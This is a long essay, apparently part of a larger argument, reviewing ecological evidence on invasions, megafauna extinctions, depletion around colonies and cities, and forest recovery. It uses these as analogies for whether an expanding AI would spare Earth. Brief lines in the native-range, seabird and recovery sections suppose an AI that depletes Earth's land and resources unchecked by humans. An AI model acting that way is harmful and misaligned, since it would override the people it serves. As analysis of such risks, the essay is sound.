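According to the enemy release hypothesis, a species that arrives somewhere new often leaves behind the predators, parasites and diseases that kept its numbers down, and so becomes more common and more damaging. There is good evidence that species lose enemies when they move. In 2003 the ecologists Charles Mitchell and Alison Power compared the diseases of 473 European plant species in Europe and in the United States, where the plants now grow wild. On average, each species was infected by 84% fewer kinds of fungus and 24% fewer kinds of virus in the United States than in Europe. The plants that had lost the largest share of their diseases were also the most widely reported as harmful invaders.

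The evidence that species become more common when they move is mixed. In 2013 John Parker and colleagues gathered studies comparing 53 invasive plants and animals at home and abroad. On average the species were larger, more fertile and more abundant abroad, but about half did no better. Jennifer Firn and colleagues had found even less difference in 2011, when they compared 26 grasses and other herbs at 39 sites in eight countries. Most were about as abundant abroad as at home, and a plant's abundance at home predicted its abundance abroad well.

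Parker's team also looked only at species that people already considered invasive, which probably exaggerates how much species benefit from moving. Most introduced species never become a serious problem. According to a rule of thumb from the 1990s, about one imported species in ten appears in the wild, one in ten of those establishes itself, and one in ten of those becomes a pest. Later counts found much higher rates for vertebrates, with about half succeeding at each step. The ash borer therefore shows how an introduction can go badly wrong, but it isn't typical of introduced species.

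Even where a species is clearly more common abroad, the reason may be unknown. Lionfish, venomous predators from the Indian and Pacific Oceans, live at far higher densities in the western Atlantic than at home. Harris, Fogg and colleagues (2020) note in *Precipitous Declines in Northern Gulf of Mexico Invasive Lionfish Populations* that the main controls on lionfish numbers in the native range remain largely unknown.

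### What protects a native range

The ash borer has spread from both north-east Asia and Michigan, yet ash forests persist in Asia while mature ash has almost disappeared around Detroit. The fact that a species spread from a place does not protect that place. A native range survives because its inhabitants can resist, eat or infect the species, and because any that could not withstand it probably died out long ago. Most inhabitants of an introduction site have never met the newcomer, and the vulnerable ones have not had time to die out, so whether they can cope with it is a matter of luck.

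The protection also depends on the checks staying in place. Velvet ash near Tianjin suffered heavily even within the beetle's native range, because the trees had not evolved with the beetle. Restraint can evolve in some species, but this beetle eats what it can on both continents, and Asian ash does not depend on its restraint.

This matters for any argument based on a place that survived the species that spread from it. The Rift Valley, which Tipler uses as his comparison, lies within humans' native range, where large mammals had evolved alongside people. The comparison is reassuring about Earth only if something on Earth could limit an AI as Asian trees and wasps limit the borer.

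### Boom and bust

Damage at an introduction site might still ease if the invader's population grew rapidly and then collapsed, a pattern ecologists call boom and bust.

The classic example is St Matthew Island in the Bering Sea, where the US Coast Guard released 29 reindeer in 1944 as an emergency food supply. The men left soon afterwards, and the island had no wolves. The biologist David Klein counted about 1,350 reindeer in 1957 and 6,000 in 1963, growth of roughly 32% a year since 1944. Nearly all of them died in the unusually harsh winter that followed. Klein found 42 alive in 1966, including only one male, which probably could not breed. The herd had disappeared by the 1980s.

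In the logistic equation, crowding slows breeding at once, so growth levels off smoothly. The reindeer overshot because their main winter food was lichen, which takes decades to grow. The island's accumulated lichen could feed thousands of animals for a few winters, but each year's growth could feed far fewer. While the herd lived off this store, the shortage did not show in its numbers. By 1963 the reindeer had eaten most of the lichen, and the carrying capacity had fallen well below the size of the herd.

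Disease may also cause a bust. Lionfish multiplied in the northern Gulf of Mexico from 2010 to 2014 and then levelled off. In August 2017 divers began to catch lionfish with open skin ulcers, which Harris and colleagues found on 40% of those they examined that month. Over the next year or so, lionfish density fell by 77 to 79% on the most crowded artificial reefs and by 75% on natural ones. The crowded reefs ended up with about as many lionfish as reefs from which researchers had previously removed them. In May 2018 the share of young fish in the catch was 84% lower than in May 2014.

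That pattern fits a disease that spreads best in crowds, and under the enemy release hypothesis, an invader might eventually pick up new enemies. But Harris and colleagues had only a correlation. Early tests found no infectious cause for the ulcers, and food shortage and cannibalism had probably already slowed the population's growth.

Reviews of invasions disagree about whether busts are rare or common. In *Stochastic colonization, transient and boom–bust dynamics shape invasions by native taxa*, Oro and Tirabassi (2026) analysed counts of 47 waterbird species that returned to 53 restored wetlands in eastern Spain between 1984 and 2023. Among 102 records of a species becoming abundant in a particular wetland, 77% showed at least one boom and bust. Only 15% showed a steady rise, the category that includes logistic growth.

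The 77% figure counts every record in which the average number of birds rose to a peak and then fell by any detectable amount. Under Oro and Tirabassi's stricter test, a wetland had to start with fewer than ten breeding pairs a year, reach an average above 50, and then lose more than half of that peak. Only 13 of the 102 records passed. Severe busts were therefore uncommon, even though numbers rarely settled smoothly at a carrying capacity. These were native birds on restored ground, so the results show that a species can boom and bust without being foreign, but they are weaker evidence of how often true invaders crash.

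Many more colonizations failed. In the other 538 records, the species stayed scarce and typically disappeared after about four years. An invader that fades before becoming numerous does a habitat little harm, but a bust comes after the boom has done its damage.

### Whether the damaged resource recovers

More than forty years after the reindeer population crashed, the lichen on St Matthew Island was still much sparser than on neighbouring Hall Island, which had never had reindeer. No large herd had grazed it since, but a warming climate had slowed its return.

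*Temporal and spatial dynamics of the emerald ash borer invasion in Connecticut* describes how the ash borer's numbers grow exponentially in a newly invaded area and fall sharply after the outbreak peaks. Around Detroit, the beetle ran out of large trees. Unlike the reindeer, it has not died out, because it survives at low density on young ash trees, which can feed a few beetles once their stems thicken.

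In *Population dynamics of ash across the eastern USA*, Ward, Liebhold and colleagues used repeated forest surveys to see whether young ash trees are surviving the emerald ash borer. Counties where officials had found the beetle by 2006 still had more than 1,200 ash seedlings per hectare in the 2013 to 2018 surveys, but ash trees between 12.7 and 17.5 cm thick were dying about twice as fast as younger ones grew to replace them. In counties the beetle reached between 2007 and 2012, deaths and replacements were about equal, and in counties it reached later, replacements still outnumbered deaths. Ward and colleagues expect ash to keep declining, perhaps until it is no longer a significant part of the forest.

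Kashian is more hopeful about green ash, because its shoots and small trees can set seed before the beetle kills them. About a fifth of the surviving trees in the 17 groves showed signs of attack, so the beetle was still killing trees, but more slowly. Kashian expects the species to persist there as a population of smaller trees but thinks it is unlikely to regain its former stature.

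## Did the human expansion out of Africa spare Africa?

People did far more damage outside Africa than in it, just as the ash borer did far more damage in Michigan than in Asia. *Homo sapiens* evolved in Africa, which still has elephants, rhinoceroses, hippopotamuses and giraffes. Australia and the Americas lost most of their largest animals, mainly after people arrived.

Human migration out of Africa can't explain this, because most people stayed. The emigrants whose descendants settled the other continents probably numbered only a few thousand, and people have lived in Africa throughout.

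### Losses by continent

*Global late Quaternary megafauna extinctions linked to humans, not climate change* (Sandom, Faurby and colleagues, 2014) lists 177 mammal species of 10 kg or more that disappeared from the world, or from a whole continent, between 132,000 and 1,000 years ago. The table shows the paper's counts alongside the history of hominins (humans and extinct relatives such as Neanderthals). The counts add up to more than 177 because some species lived on several continents.

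| Continent | Large mammal species lost | Hominins present before *Homo sapiens*? |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | 18 | Yes, for millions of years |
| Europe | 19 | Yes, in most of it |
| Asia | 38 | Yes, in most of it |
| Australasia | 26 | No |
| North America | 43 | No |
| South America | 62 | No |

Proportions show the contrast better, because Africa started with so many large mammals. No country in sub-Saharan Africa lost more than 13% of its large mammal species, while California lost 53% and Uruguay 78%. *The late-Quaternary megafauna extinctions*, a review by Svenning, Lemoine and colleagues (2024), reports that only 11 of the world's 57 species of plant-eaters weighing a tonne or more survived to the year 1000. All 11 live in Africa or southern Asia.

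Africa did not escape entirely. Its losses include an elephant, a giant buffalo, a giant warthog and several antelopes.

### Prey that had met hunters before

The leading explanation is that animals outside Africa were naive to human hunters. African animals lived alongside hominins for millions of years while hominin hunting slowly improved, so they had time to adapt to each advance. Animals in Australia and the Americas met skilled hunters all at once.

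To test this, Sandom and colleagues divided the world into sub-Saharan Africa, the parts of Eurasia with earlier hominins, and the lands where *Homo sapiens* was the first hominin to arrive. Losses rose in that order. This division alone accounted for 64% of the variation between countries, while the best model using only climate accounted for 20%.

A little wariness could decide whether a slow-breeding animal survived. The earlier formula for emigration, *K*(1 − *m*/*r*), also works for hunting, and a population dies out if its loss rate *m* exceeds its growth rate *r*. Suppose hunters kill 6% of every species each year. An antelope population that can grow by 40% a year stays at 85% of its carrying capacity, but a population of giants that can grow by only 5% a year dies out. If the giants are wary enough to halve the hunters' success, they lose 3% a year and survive at 40% of their carrying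 capacity.

Svenning and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how African animals adapted. Heavily hunted species today tend to become smaller and breed more, and ancient ones may have done the same. Alternatively, individual species may have adapted little, and hominins may have killed off Africa's most vulnerable species long ago. Giant tortoises, which are slow and easy to catch, fit this second explanation. The largest disappeared first from Africa, then from mainland Eurasia, later from Australia and the Americas, and last from remote islands.

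### The moa

New Zealand is the best place to see the effects of a sudden human arrival, because people reached it recently enough for the arrival to be dated closely. Before then, the islands had nine species of moa, flightless birds, the largest of which weighed more than 200 kg. According to Science News' *Few humans were needed to wipe out New Zealand's moa*, moa lived long, produced few young and had never met a predator as efficient as a human.

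Moa were not already dying out when people reached New Zealand. *Extinct New Zealand megafauna were not in decline before human colonization* (Morten Allentoft and colleagues, 2014) analyzed DNA from 281 moa and found that their genetic diversity was stable over their last 5,000 years. One species, the South Island giant moa, may have been increasing. Live Science's *Humans to Blame for Giant Bird's Extinction* puts that species' population at up to 9,200 when Polynesians landed.

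*New Zealand's moa were exterminated by an extremely low-density human population* (2014), by Richard Holdaway, Chris Jacomb and colleagues, estimates how long the moa survived hunting and how many people lived there at the time. To date the start of hunting, the team used 93 pieces of moa eggshell from the earliest settlements in the eastern South Island, all first occupied after a volcanic eruption in about 1314. To date the extinction, they used 270 dates on moa remains from places where people had not lived. Moa vanished from the eastern lowlands 70 to 80 years after the first evidence that people ate them, and from the rest of the South Island about 20 years later. The last known birds lived in the mountains of north-west Nelson, and the team put the final extinction within a decade of 1425.

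The whole process took little more than a century, or perhaps somewhat longer. *Vital evidence*, a study of radiocarbon dating in New Zealand, dates the first colonization to the mid to late thirteenth century and finds that widespread settlement came only later.

Holdaway and colleagues estimated human numbers by starting from about 400 founders, a figure based on earlier research, and applying growth rates that other human populations have achieved. At the height of moa hunting, New Zealand had fewer than 1,500 people, or about one per 100 square kilometres. By the time the last moa died, there may have been 2,500.

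Such a small number of people could do this because slow breeders produce a small surplus. In the logistic model, the largest catch a population can sustain is *rK*/4 a year, where *r* is its maximum growth rate and *K* is its carrying capacity. It can sustain this catch when it is at half of *K*. If the giant moa had a *K* of 9,200 and could increase by 10% a year, which is probably generous, hunters could take at most 230 birds a year. The founding settlers alone would have exceeded that if each had eaten one bird a year. Settlers also took eggs and cleared habitat.

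Sean Tomlinson, quoted in Scimex's *Retracing the last places moa lived*, says that moa probably disappeared first from the rich lowlands that settlers preferred, and that they declined more slowly at higher altitudes and further inland. These remote refuges delayed their extinction by only a few decades.

The continents are a harder case because a mammoth population could lose one region and persist in another, while moa had nowhere else to go. Svenning and colleagues reject the idea that hunters exterminated the continents' large animals very quickly, because kill sites of extinct animals in South America span about 10,000 years. Nobody has found a kill site in Australia. The moa extinction shows that a sparse human population can exterminate large animals, but not that every extinction was as fast or had the same cause.

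### Climate

Climate change, the obvious rival explanation, seems to explain the extinctions less well than human expansion does. The climate swung between ice ages and warm periods while the animals were disappearing, and temperatures changed relatively little in Africa. But Sandom and colleagues point out that South America had similar climate changes to Africa and lost more species than any other continent. Earlier ice ages were also just as severe as the latest one and did not cause comparable losses. Elephants and their relatives, for example, lived in North America for 16 million years, through every previous ice age, and vanished during or after the latest one.

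Genetic evidence also counts against climate as the cause. The two copies of DNA in a single animal differ more if its ancestors came from a large population, and the pattern of differences shows roughly how that population changed over time. In *Worldwide Late Pleistocene and Early Holocene population declines in extant megafauna* (2023), Bergman, Pedersen and colleagues used this method on 139 living large species. They fitted a model of population size based on climate to the period from 742,000 to 100,000 years ago, then used it to predict later populations. The predictions were about right until 75,000 years ago and then increasingly too high. The most accurate of the 32 models they compared used only the spread of *Homo sapiens*.

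Population declines became steeper in every region, including Africa, sometime between 76,000 and 32,000 years ago. As a result, many of the African species that survived had smaller populations.

Researchers still disagree about what caused the late Quaternary megafauna extinctions. *The state of the late Quaternary megafauna extinction debate* (2025) reviewed 360 papers and found that 23% named people as the main cause, 23% named climate and 20% named a mixture of the two. Most of the others named no main cause. Papers in ecology journals tended to favour people as the cause, while those in journals of ice-age science tended to favour climate. *Quantitative global analysis of the role of climate and people* (2012) found that models combining human arrival with climate explained the extinctions best.

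The even split is limited evidence because many of these papers each cover a single region, where a change in climate often happened to coincide with a loss. Explaining why the continents differ requires comparing them, and the global studies in the review overwhelmingly favour people as the cause.

### Disease

The pattern across continents can't show why African animals did better. In Sandom's analysis, sub-Saharan Africa is its own category, so anything peculiar to Africa would look like an effect of its long human history. For example, parasites that had evolved alongside hominins may have kept human numbers low in Africa, while emigrants left many of those parasites behind, which ecologists call enemy release.

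The tsetse fly is the best-known example. It carries parasites that most wild mammals tolerate but that cause sleeping sickness in people and a wasting disease in cattle. The fly has kept herders out of large areas of savannah, leaving room for wildlife. But cattle have been in sub-Saharan Africa for only a few thousand years, so their diseases can't explain how elephants survived the hundred thousand years before that.

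Sleeping sickness and malaria could have limited hunters for longer. It is doubtful that this was enough to spare the animals, since people exterminated the moa at a density of one person per 100 square kilometres. The Hadza, who hunt and gather in the savannah of northern Tanzania, have lived at more than twenty times that density. Even at a tenth of the Hadza's density, ancient Africans would have been numerous enough to wipe out naive prey. Disease may have reduced the pressure on African animals, but the animals probably also had some resistance to hunters.

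### Africa's earlier extinctions

How light Africa's losses appear also depends on when the count begins. Sabre-toothed cats had disappeared from sub-Saharan Africa well before the last 132,000 years, and until about 700,000 years ago the region had more kinds of giant plant-eater than it has now. If early hominins caused these losses, Africa had its own wave of extinctions before the period that the usual figures cover.

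Butchery marks show that hominins ate some of the lost animals, including a heavily built relative of the giraffe and a giant baboon-like monkey, but the marks don't prove that hominins exterminated them. The case is stronger for predators, which hominins could have harmed by competing for meat. According to *Early Pleistocene faunivorous hominins were not kleptoparasitic*, the range of ecological roles that East African carnivores fill has shrunk by more than 99% since the Pliocene, which ended 2.6 million years ago. The losses match the growth of hominin brains but not changes in climate.

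The evidence on plant-eaters points the other way. *Disruption of trait-environment relationships in African megafauna occurred in the middle Pleistocene* dates the start of their decline in eastern Africa to about 5 million years ago, when grassland was spreading and no hominin could hunt large game. In *Lower speciation, not higher extinction, drove African megaherbivore diversity collapse*, Cantalapiedra, Lazagabaster and colleagues (2026) modelled the history of 396 species of African hoofed mammals and elephants over 23 million years. As the continent dried, extinction rates roughly tripled for animals of all sizes. At the driest times, species under 45 kg died out only slightly faster than those over a tonne, but they gave rise to new species 2.2 times as fast. The number of giant species fell because too few new ones evolved to replace those that died out.

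Both accounts could be right, since hominins may have displaced predators while drought reduced the plant-eaters, but neither is well established. Hominin brains grew and Africa dried over the same few million years, so a trend that matches one will tend to match the other. Cantalapiedra's model included measures of drying and grassland but none of hominins. It also showed no sign that large species in Africa were more likely to go extinct during the last 130,000 years, whereas Svenning and colleagues find that the largest animals fared worst even there.

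If Cantalapiedra's team is right, hunters did not eliminate Africa's vulnerable plant-eaters in advance. Adaptation, or some limit on the hunters, would then have to explain why the remaining species survived.

### The last two centuries

Africa's human population has grown from roughly 100 million in 1800 to more than 1.5 billion, and firearms, railways and foreign markets for ivory and hides arrived in the same period. Hunters and settlers at the Cape wiped out the bluebuck, an antelope, by about 1800 and the quagga, a kind of zebra, by 1883.

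Most species survive, but many have become scarce. Bergman and colleagues cite an estimate of about 27 million African elephants, based on records of the ivory trade in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. A 2016 assessment by the International Union for Conservation of Nature counted about 415,000. The older figure is rough, but if it is close, the elephant population has fallen by about 98%. Black rhinoceroses fell from around 65,000 in 1970 to about 2,400 in the mid-1990s, mostly because poachers killed them for their horns.

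Disease and farming added to the losses from hunting. In the 1890s rinderpest, a cattle virus that arrived with imported livestock, killed enormous numbers of buffalo and wildebeest. Farms have since taken over much of the land that wild animals used.

### Restraint or weakness?

African animals might have survived because people chose to leave enough of them alive, or because people could not kill them fast enough. If restraint was an old human habit, emigrants should have taken it with them. Yet Australia, the Americas and, much later, New Zealand suffered severe animal losses after people arrived. Restraint should also have protected African animals when weapons improved, but it didn't.

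Much of the demand for ivory came from Europe, Asia and North America, and colonists did a good deal of the shooting. Many African societies had taboos on killing certain animals, or chiefs who controlled the hunt. These rules may have worked earlier, but the collapse shows that they could not withstand guns and a world market.

Weakness explains the record better if it means that the hunters were weak relative to their prey. By 50,000 years ago, people in Africa were presumably as skilled as those who left, and their descendants hunted with bows and poisoned arrows. Yet elephants and buffalo lived beside them until the hunters gained the advantage.

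Deliberate restraint has since saved some species. Thanks to reserves, guards and hunting laws, the southern white rhinoceros grew from fewer than a hundred animals around 1900 to about 20,000 a little over a century later. But people began protecting the species after they had gained the power to exterminate it and had nearly done so.

The evidence is fairly strong that early restraint did not save Africa's large animals. It is much weaker on whether they survived because they were wary of humans, because disease limited humans, or because the most vulnerable species had already died out. Africa is a single case, and researchers have studied its mainland extinctions far less than those of Australia and the Americas. Southern Asia offers some independent support for the idea that living alongside hominins for a long time helped large animals survive, since hominins arrived there early and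 its losses were also light. But Southern Asia also has tropical diseases, and it lost some large animals before the period covered by the extinction counts.

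## Do expanders with a home base use up what lies nearest first?

Animals and enterprises that gather resources around a fixed base and must return to it are called *central-place foragers*. They usually do run down nearby resources first, because travel takes time or money. Examples include a seabird feeding a chick and a city, neither of which can move its base. The hunters who exterminated the moa, by contrast, could move camp when the birds nearby became scarce.

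### How travel costs concentrate the damage

Suppose a seabird flies at 40 km an hour and must bring home ten fish from a ten-hour trip. Beside the colony it can fish for the whole ten hours, so it needs to catch only one fish an hour. If it fishes 100 km away, it spends five hours in the air and needs two fish an hour. At 160 km it needs five. In general, a bird that must collect *L* fish in a trip of *T* hours needs a catch rate of

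*L* / (*T* − 2*d*/*v*)

at distance *d*, where *v* is its flying speed.

Birds that can choose will fish wherever a trip yields the most food for the time it takes. If the water beside the colony yields two fish an hour, no bird gains by flying 100 km for the same catch rate, so the birds crowd into the nearby water and deplete it. The longer flight is worthwhile only when the nearby water is less than half as good as the water 100 km out. Food therefore becomes more plentiful with distance from the colony. The same tradeoff would apply to an AI whose factories were all on Earth, with launch costs in place of flying time.

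Beavers do something similar on land, where they cut trees and must drag them back to water. *Wolves alter the trajectory of forests* (Gable, Johnson-Bice et al., 2023) shows a pond in Minnesota where beavers had removed almost every aspen within 20 to 30 metres. Beavers leave conifers standing, so a ring of conifers often forms around their ponds. Longer trips are also more dangerous. Gable et al. found that wolves killed beavers on longer feeding trails than the beavers typically used, which suggests that wolves protect the forest further out by keeping beavers close to the water.

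### Flying fish around Ascension Island

In 1963 the ornithologist Philip Ashmole proposed that a large seabird colony depletes the prey around it. As the colony grows, the depleted zone widens, until parents have to fly too far to raise enough chicks for the colony to keep growing. Ecologists call the zone *Ashmole's halo*. For decades they had little direct evidence of it, because fish in the open ocean are hard to count.

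The best evidence comes from Ascension Island in the tropical Atlantic, where Ashmole had developed the idea. About a million seabirds breed there, far from any other colony. For *Direct evidence of a prey depletion "halo" surrounding a pelagic predator colony* (2021), Weber, Richardson and colleagues surveyed the surrounding ocean from a fishery patrol vessel between 2016 and 2019. On 192 one-hour transects covering more than 2,800 km in total, observers counted seabirds and the flying fish that the ship startled into the air.

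Flying fish averaged 0.5 per kilometre beside the island and 7 per kilometre beyond 220 km. Under a stricter statistical test, the edge of the halo was at least 154 km from the island. Groups of fish were as frequent near the island as far away, but the groups near it were smaller and sparser. The density of large seabirds fell with distance from the island.

The researchers also analysed 304 foraging trips by nesting boobies and frigatebirds that carried GPS trackers. The birds spent little time right beside the island, but fishing pressure per square kilometre was still highest there because that water covers such a small area. Brown boobies fished closest to home, masked boobies further out and frigatebirds furthest.

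Fish might also be scarce near an island for reasons unrelated to birds. The team tested more than a dozen possible influences on the counts, including water depth and temperature. Flying fish were less common over shallow or cooler water, but distance from the island was by far the best predictor even after the team accounted for this. Tuna, dolphins and other predators also eat flying fish, but they have no nests to return to. Underwater mountains in the area also have shallow water and gatherings of large fish, but no nesting birds. Flying fish were no scarcer near these mountains once the team accounted for depth and the other influences.

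It is less certain that the birds ate the missing fish, because frequent attacks could also drive fish away. Weber and colleagues estimated that the colony's roughly 24,000 boobies and frigatebirds, with their chicks, eat 10.7 tonnes of flying fish a day, or about 38 million fish in a breeding season. By this estimate, the birds eat up to 1,850 fish per square kilometre in a season at one kilometre from the island. Beyond the halo, a square kilometre holds only about 1,400 fish at any one time, so the birds near the island depend on fish that swim in from outside.

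The team put these figures into a model in which fish wander at random, as animals do in the Fisher-KPP equation. A halo formed within one breeding season, so predation alone could explain the pattern. But the real halo was deeper than the modelled one, so either the birds eat more than the team estimated or some fish also avoid the island.

Evidence from other colonies is more mixed. Langley, Cox and colleagues (2024), in *Competition and Facilitation Influence Central Place Foraging Ecology*, recorded 1,590 dives by gannets from a Welsh colony of about 36,000 pairs. Very few dives were within 50 km of home, which fits a halo. But dives became deeper further out, whereas the researchers had predicted they would become shallower because fish there should be easier to catch.

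Phillips, Fayet and colleagues (2021), in *Foraging conditions for breeding penguins improve with distance from colony*, tracked chinstrap penguins in the South Orkney Islands, near Antarctica. Judging by how the penguins divided their time on each dive, feeding was poorer near the colony but improved there over the season. If the penguins were depleting their prey, a natural seasonal increase in food more than made up for it. A halo of depleted prey therefore depends on how fast the prey is replaced as well as on how many animals are eating it.

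### Oysters and growing cities

Oysters can't swim in to replace those that people take. In *Fishing Down the Coast* (2004), Michael Kirby used historical records to reconstruct the growth and collapse of oyster fisheries in eastern North America, western North America and eastern Australia. He found that on each coast, collapse began in the estuaries nearest a growing city and then moved along the shore. As local beds failed, merchants brought oysters from further away, partly for food and partly to restock the exhausted beds.

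*Indigenous oyster fisheries persisted for millennia and should inform future management* (Reeder-Myers, Braje and colleagues, 2022) summarizes Kirby's dates for the collapse of oyster fisheries. Fisheries in and around New York City collapsed in the early nineteenth century. Collapse then spread south along the Atlantic coast and into the Gulf of Mexico through the early twentieth century. On the west coast, San Francisco Bay's fishery began to fail soon after the gold rush of 1849, and the commercial fishery for native oysters had disappeared from the whole coast by the 1920s.

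San Francisco bought oysters from distant beds while it was still harvesting its own bay, and the distant supply did not save the local oysters. According to HistoryLink's *Shoalwater Bay oysters begin feeding San Francisco in 1851*, the city was by then buying oysters from what is now Willapa Bay, nearly 1,000 km to the north. By the early 1900s Willapa Bay was also exporting about 350,000 bushels of young oysters a year, mostly to San Francisco Bay.

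Catch records are an imperfect guide to how many oysters are left, because catches also fall when prices drop or fishers leave. *Historical ecology with real numbers* instead compares the past and present extent of the oyster grounds. In a region that includes New York, about two-thirds of the area and weight of oysters has disappeared since the late nineteenth century, by which time the first collapses had already happened. Losses on the Pacific coast were even greater.

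Kirby's Australian case is the weakest of the three. In *The Disappearance of Oyster Reefs from Eastern Australian Estuaries*, Ogburn, White and Mcphee (2007) blame the loss on mudworm, a parasite that they think arrived with live oysters from New Zealand. They compiled the year in which inspectors first reported mass deaths from mudworm in each estuary. The Georges River, on the edge of Sydney, and the Tweed River, more than 600 km to the north, both had outbreaks in 1887. Wallis Lake, much closer to Sydney than the Tweed, had none until 1899. Outbreaks usually came within a few years after oysters arrived from New Zealand or from infected estuaries. Reefs also vanished from some estuaries that nobody had dredged.

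But these dates record a disease, and fishers had stripped many beds before it appeared. In the 1850s to 1870s, Sydney merchants leased whole rivers, and their crews raked up oysters for food and lime. In one estuary, a man who had once collected 15 to 20 bags a day could later collect only three or four. Crews that returned about three years later got six or seven at most. Ogburn and colleagues accept that dredging did serious harm but argue that it can't explain why the reefs never recovered. City demand may still have contributed indirectly, since merchants imported the New Zealand oysters because they were cheap.

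The longer history of the same coasts shows that people can harvest nearby oysters without destroying them. Reeder-Myers and colleagues studied shell heaps that Indigenous peoples of North America and Australia built up over more than 5,000 years, and found that depletion was rare and local. Four sites at the mouth of the Rhode River, on Chesapeake Bay, hold the shells of about 58 million oysters.

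Reeder-Myers and colleagues attribute this record largely to careful management. The Quandamooka people of Queensland, for example, build artificial reefs from old shells and restock them with young oysters. But such practices are hard to detect in ancient remains, and light fishing could leave the same record. The Rhode River oysters accumulated over about 700 years, at an average of about 83,000 a year. Commercial fleets took about 1.7 billion oysters from Chesapeake Bay in the single season of 1891–92. Even with many more sites around the bay, the earlier annual harvest was probably far smaller. People without dredges also worked mostly in shallow water and left the deeper beds alone.

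### Logging around Dar es Salaam

The German landowner and economist Johann Heinrich von Thünen worked out in the nineteenth century how distance from a market should affect land use. Each piece of land should be used for whatever earns the most after costs, including transport. Valuable hardwood sells for enough to cover a long journey, but cheap charcoal doesn't. Loggers should therefore take the best timber over a wide area first, then return for poorer timber, and finally turn what remains near the market into charcoal.

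Ahrends, Burgess and colleagues (2010), in *Predictable waves of sequential forest degradation and biodiversity loss*, tested this around Dar es Salaam, Tanzania's largest city. They compared records from 11 coastal forests surveyed in the early 1990s with a new survey of ten forests, including eight of the original 11, in 2004 and 2005. These forests were 10 to 220 km from the city by road. In the second survey, they measured about 12,000 trees and stumps and counted charcoal pits.

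| | 1991 | 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Charcoal is the main use | Up to 20 km from the city | Up to 50 km |
| Charcoal burning reaches | 50 km | 170 km |
| Low- and medium-value timber is the main product | 20 to 50 km | 50 to 170 km |
| Logging of high-value timber begins at | 50 km | 170 km |

The zone where charcoal burning was the main use expanded by about 2 km a year, while the inner edge of high-value logging retreated by about 9 km a year. Prices help to explain the movement, because scarcity near the city raised the price of charcoal and made it profitable to burn more distant forests. Between 1997 and 2007 the price rose from 18 to 27 US cents a kilogram after inflation. If a kilogram cost 10 cents to make and a tenth of a cent to carry one kilometre, the greatest distance at which charcoal was profitable would have grown from 80 to 170 km.

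In 2005, forests within 20 km of Dar es Salaam had 25 trees per hectare, compared with 193 in forests at least 200 km away. Samples of equal size contained 8 to 13 tree species in the nearest forest and 41 to 52 in the furthest. Two of the most valuable timber species had disappeared from the forests surveyed. All the trees cut by loggers within 20 km were below the legal minimum size, which suggests that logging continued after the mature timber had run out.

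Ahrends and colleagues found no link between a forest's condition and the rules or institutions that governed it, but with only ten forests, they could easily have missed a modest effect. Kisiju, the one forest in the study without legal reserve status in 1991, had been cleared completely by 2005, so reserve status may have saved the others from complete clearance. The forests supplied timber to buyers overseas as well as to a growing city.

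### Forests that came back

Damage near a home base can reverse. In 1992 the geographer Alexander Mather used the term *forest transition* for the point at which a country's forest stops shrinking and begins to grow. France's forest has roughly doubled since the early nineteenth century. Forest covered less than 5% of Denmark around 1800 and covers about 15% today. Scotland's share has risen from about 5% in 1900 to 19%. Paris, Copenhagen and Glasgow grew much larger during the same period.

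Coal replaced much of the wood that people would otherwise have burned for fuel. The historian E. A. Wrigley estimated that replacing the energy from Britain's coal in about 1815 would have taken 15 million acres of extra woodland, more than a quarter of the area of Great Britain. At the same rate, replacing the coal mined in 1913 would have taken woodland five times the area of the island. These figures overstate how much forest coal saved, because people without coal would have used far less energy.

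Farmers also came to need less land for each tonne of food. English wheat fields yielded perhaps 1.5 tonnes a hectare around 1800 and now yield about 8. As production concentrated on good soils, farmers abandoned steep and stony land, and trees grew back on much of it.

Imports moved some of the remaining demand abroad. The historian Kenneth Pomeranz calculated that Britain would have needed 23 million more acres of pasture, more than all its existing crop and grazing land, to replace the cotton it imported from the Americas in 1830 with home-grown wool. Britain also bought timber from the Baltic and Canada, and later grain from the prairies. Nobody can say exactly what share of Europe's new forest depended on each cause, because the causes reinforced one another. Coal, for instance, powered the ships and railways that carried the grain.

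Research on more recent transitions gives better estimates of *displaced land use*, the land a country uses abroad through trade. Researchers convert a country's imports into hectares by dividing the amount of each product by the yield where it was grown. They then subtract the land used to produce the country's exports and compare the result with the area of forest it has regained.

In 2010, Patrick Meyfroidt, Thomas Rudel and Eric Lambin studied this displacement in seven developing countries whose forests had begun to recover, including China, Vietnam and Costa Rica. Trade in wood alone displaced land use abroad equal to 74% of the regained forest. Including farm products lowered the figure to 22%, because these countries exported more food than they imported. In the last five years of the study period, this net figure rose to 52%. A 2019 study led by Florence Pendrill found that deforestation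 linked to imports offset about a third of the net forest gains in countries where forest loss had given way to regrowth.

By these estimates, much of the recovery was a real gain for the world's forests, but a large part of the damage had moved abroad. The method counts a hectare of young plantation as equal to a hectare of ancient rainforest, which makes the exchange look better than it is. It also can't show how much forest would have survived abroad without the trade.

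Returning forests may be very different from the ones they replace. Much of Scotland's new woodland is planted with North American conifers. The aurochs, the wild ancestor of cattle, once lived in forests across Europe, but the last one died in Poland in 1627. Europe's forests were therefore only partly spared, because they recovered too late for some of their original species.

### Boom and bust in the Amazon

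Frontier settlers might instead prosper while they clear the forest and become poor again once it has gone. In 2009 Ana Rodrigues and colleagues compared 286 municipalities in the Brazilian Amazon at different stages of clearing. Income, literacy and life expectancy were highest where clearing was active. They were about equally low where clearing had barely begun and where most of the forest was already gone.

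The study compared different municipalities in a single year, 2000, so it couldn't show that any one of them had risen and fallen. The long-cleared municipalities might have been poorer all along. Later teams led by Diana Weinhold and Jill Caviglia-Harris followed the same municipalities over time, which is a better test, and found no general bust. Their results suggest that people behind the frontier usually went on becoming better off.

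The dispute is about the settlers' welfare, which can improve without the forest recovering. Trees have begun to grow back on roughly a fifth of the cleared land in the Brazilian Amazon, but farmers often clear the young growth again within a few years. If the boom-and-bust account is wrong, settlers have less reason to abandon old frontier land, and the forest is less likely to grow back.

### What allowed recovery

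Cheaper supplies from elsewhere probably did the most to start Europe's recovery, because they made poor farmland hardly worth ploughing. But outside supplies let a resource recover only if it can regrow and nobody wants the land for something else. Trees can reseed an abandoned hillside, but not if it has been built over. Young oysters need a hard surface such as old shell to settle on, so a bed that dredgers have scraped down to mud may stay bare after the fishing stops. Supplies from space could take pressure off Earth in a similar way only if they took less effort to obtain than Earth's own and the AI had no other worthwhile use for the land.

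Owners with a long-term stake can also help. In 1805 Denmark required landowners to keep their remaining high forest and fence livestock out of it, and those forests survived. Oyster merchants in New South Wales had little reason to leave oysters for later, because their leases had no basis in law. In 1877 a government commission recommended that the colony cancel these leases and offer fifty-year leases instead.

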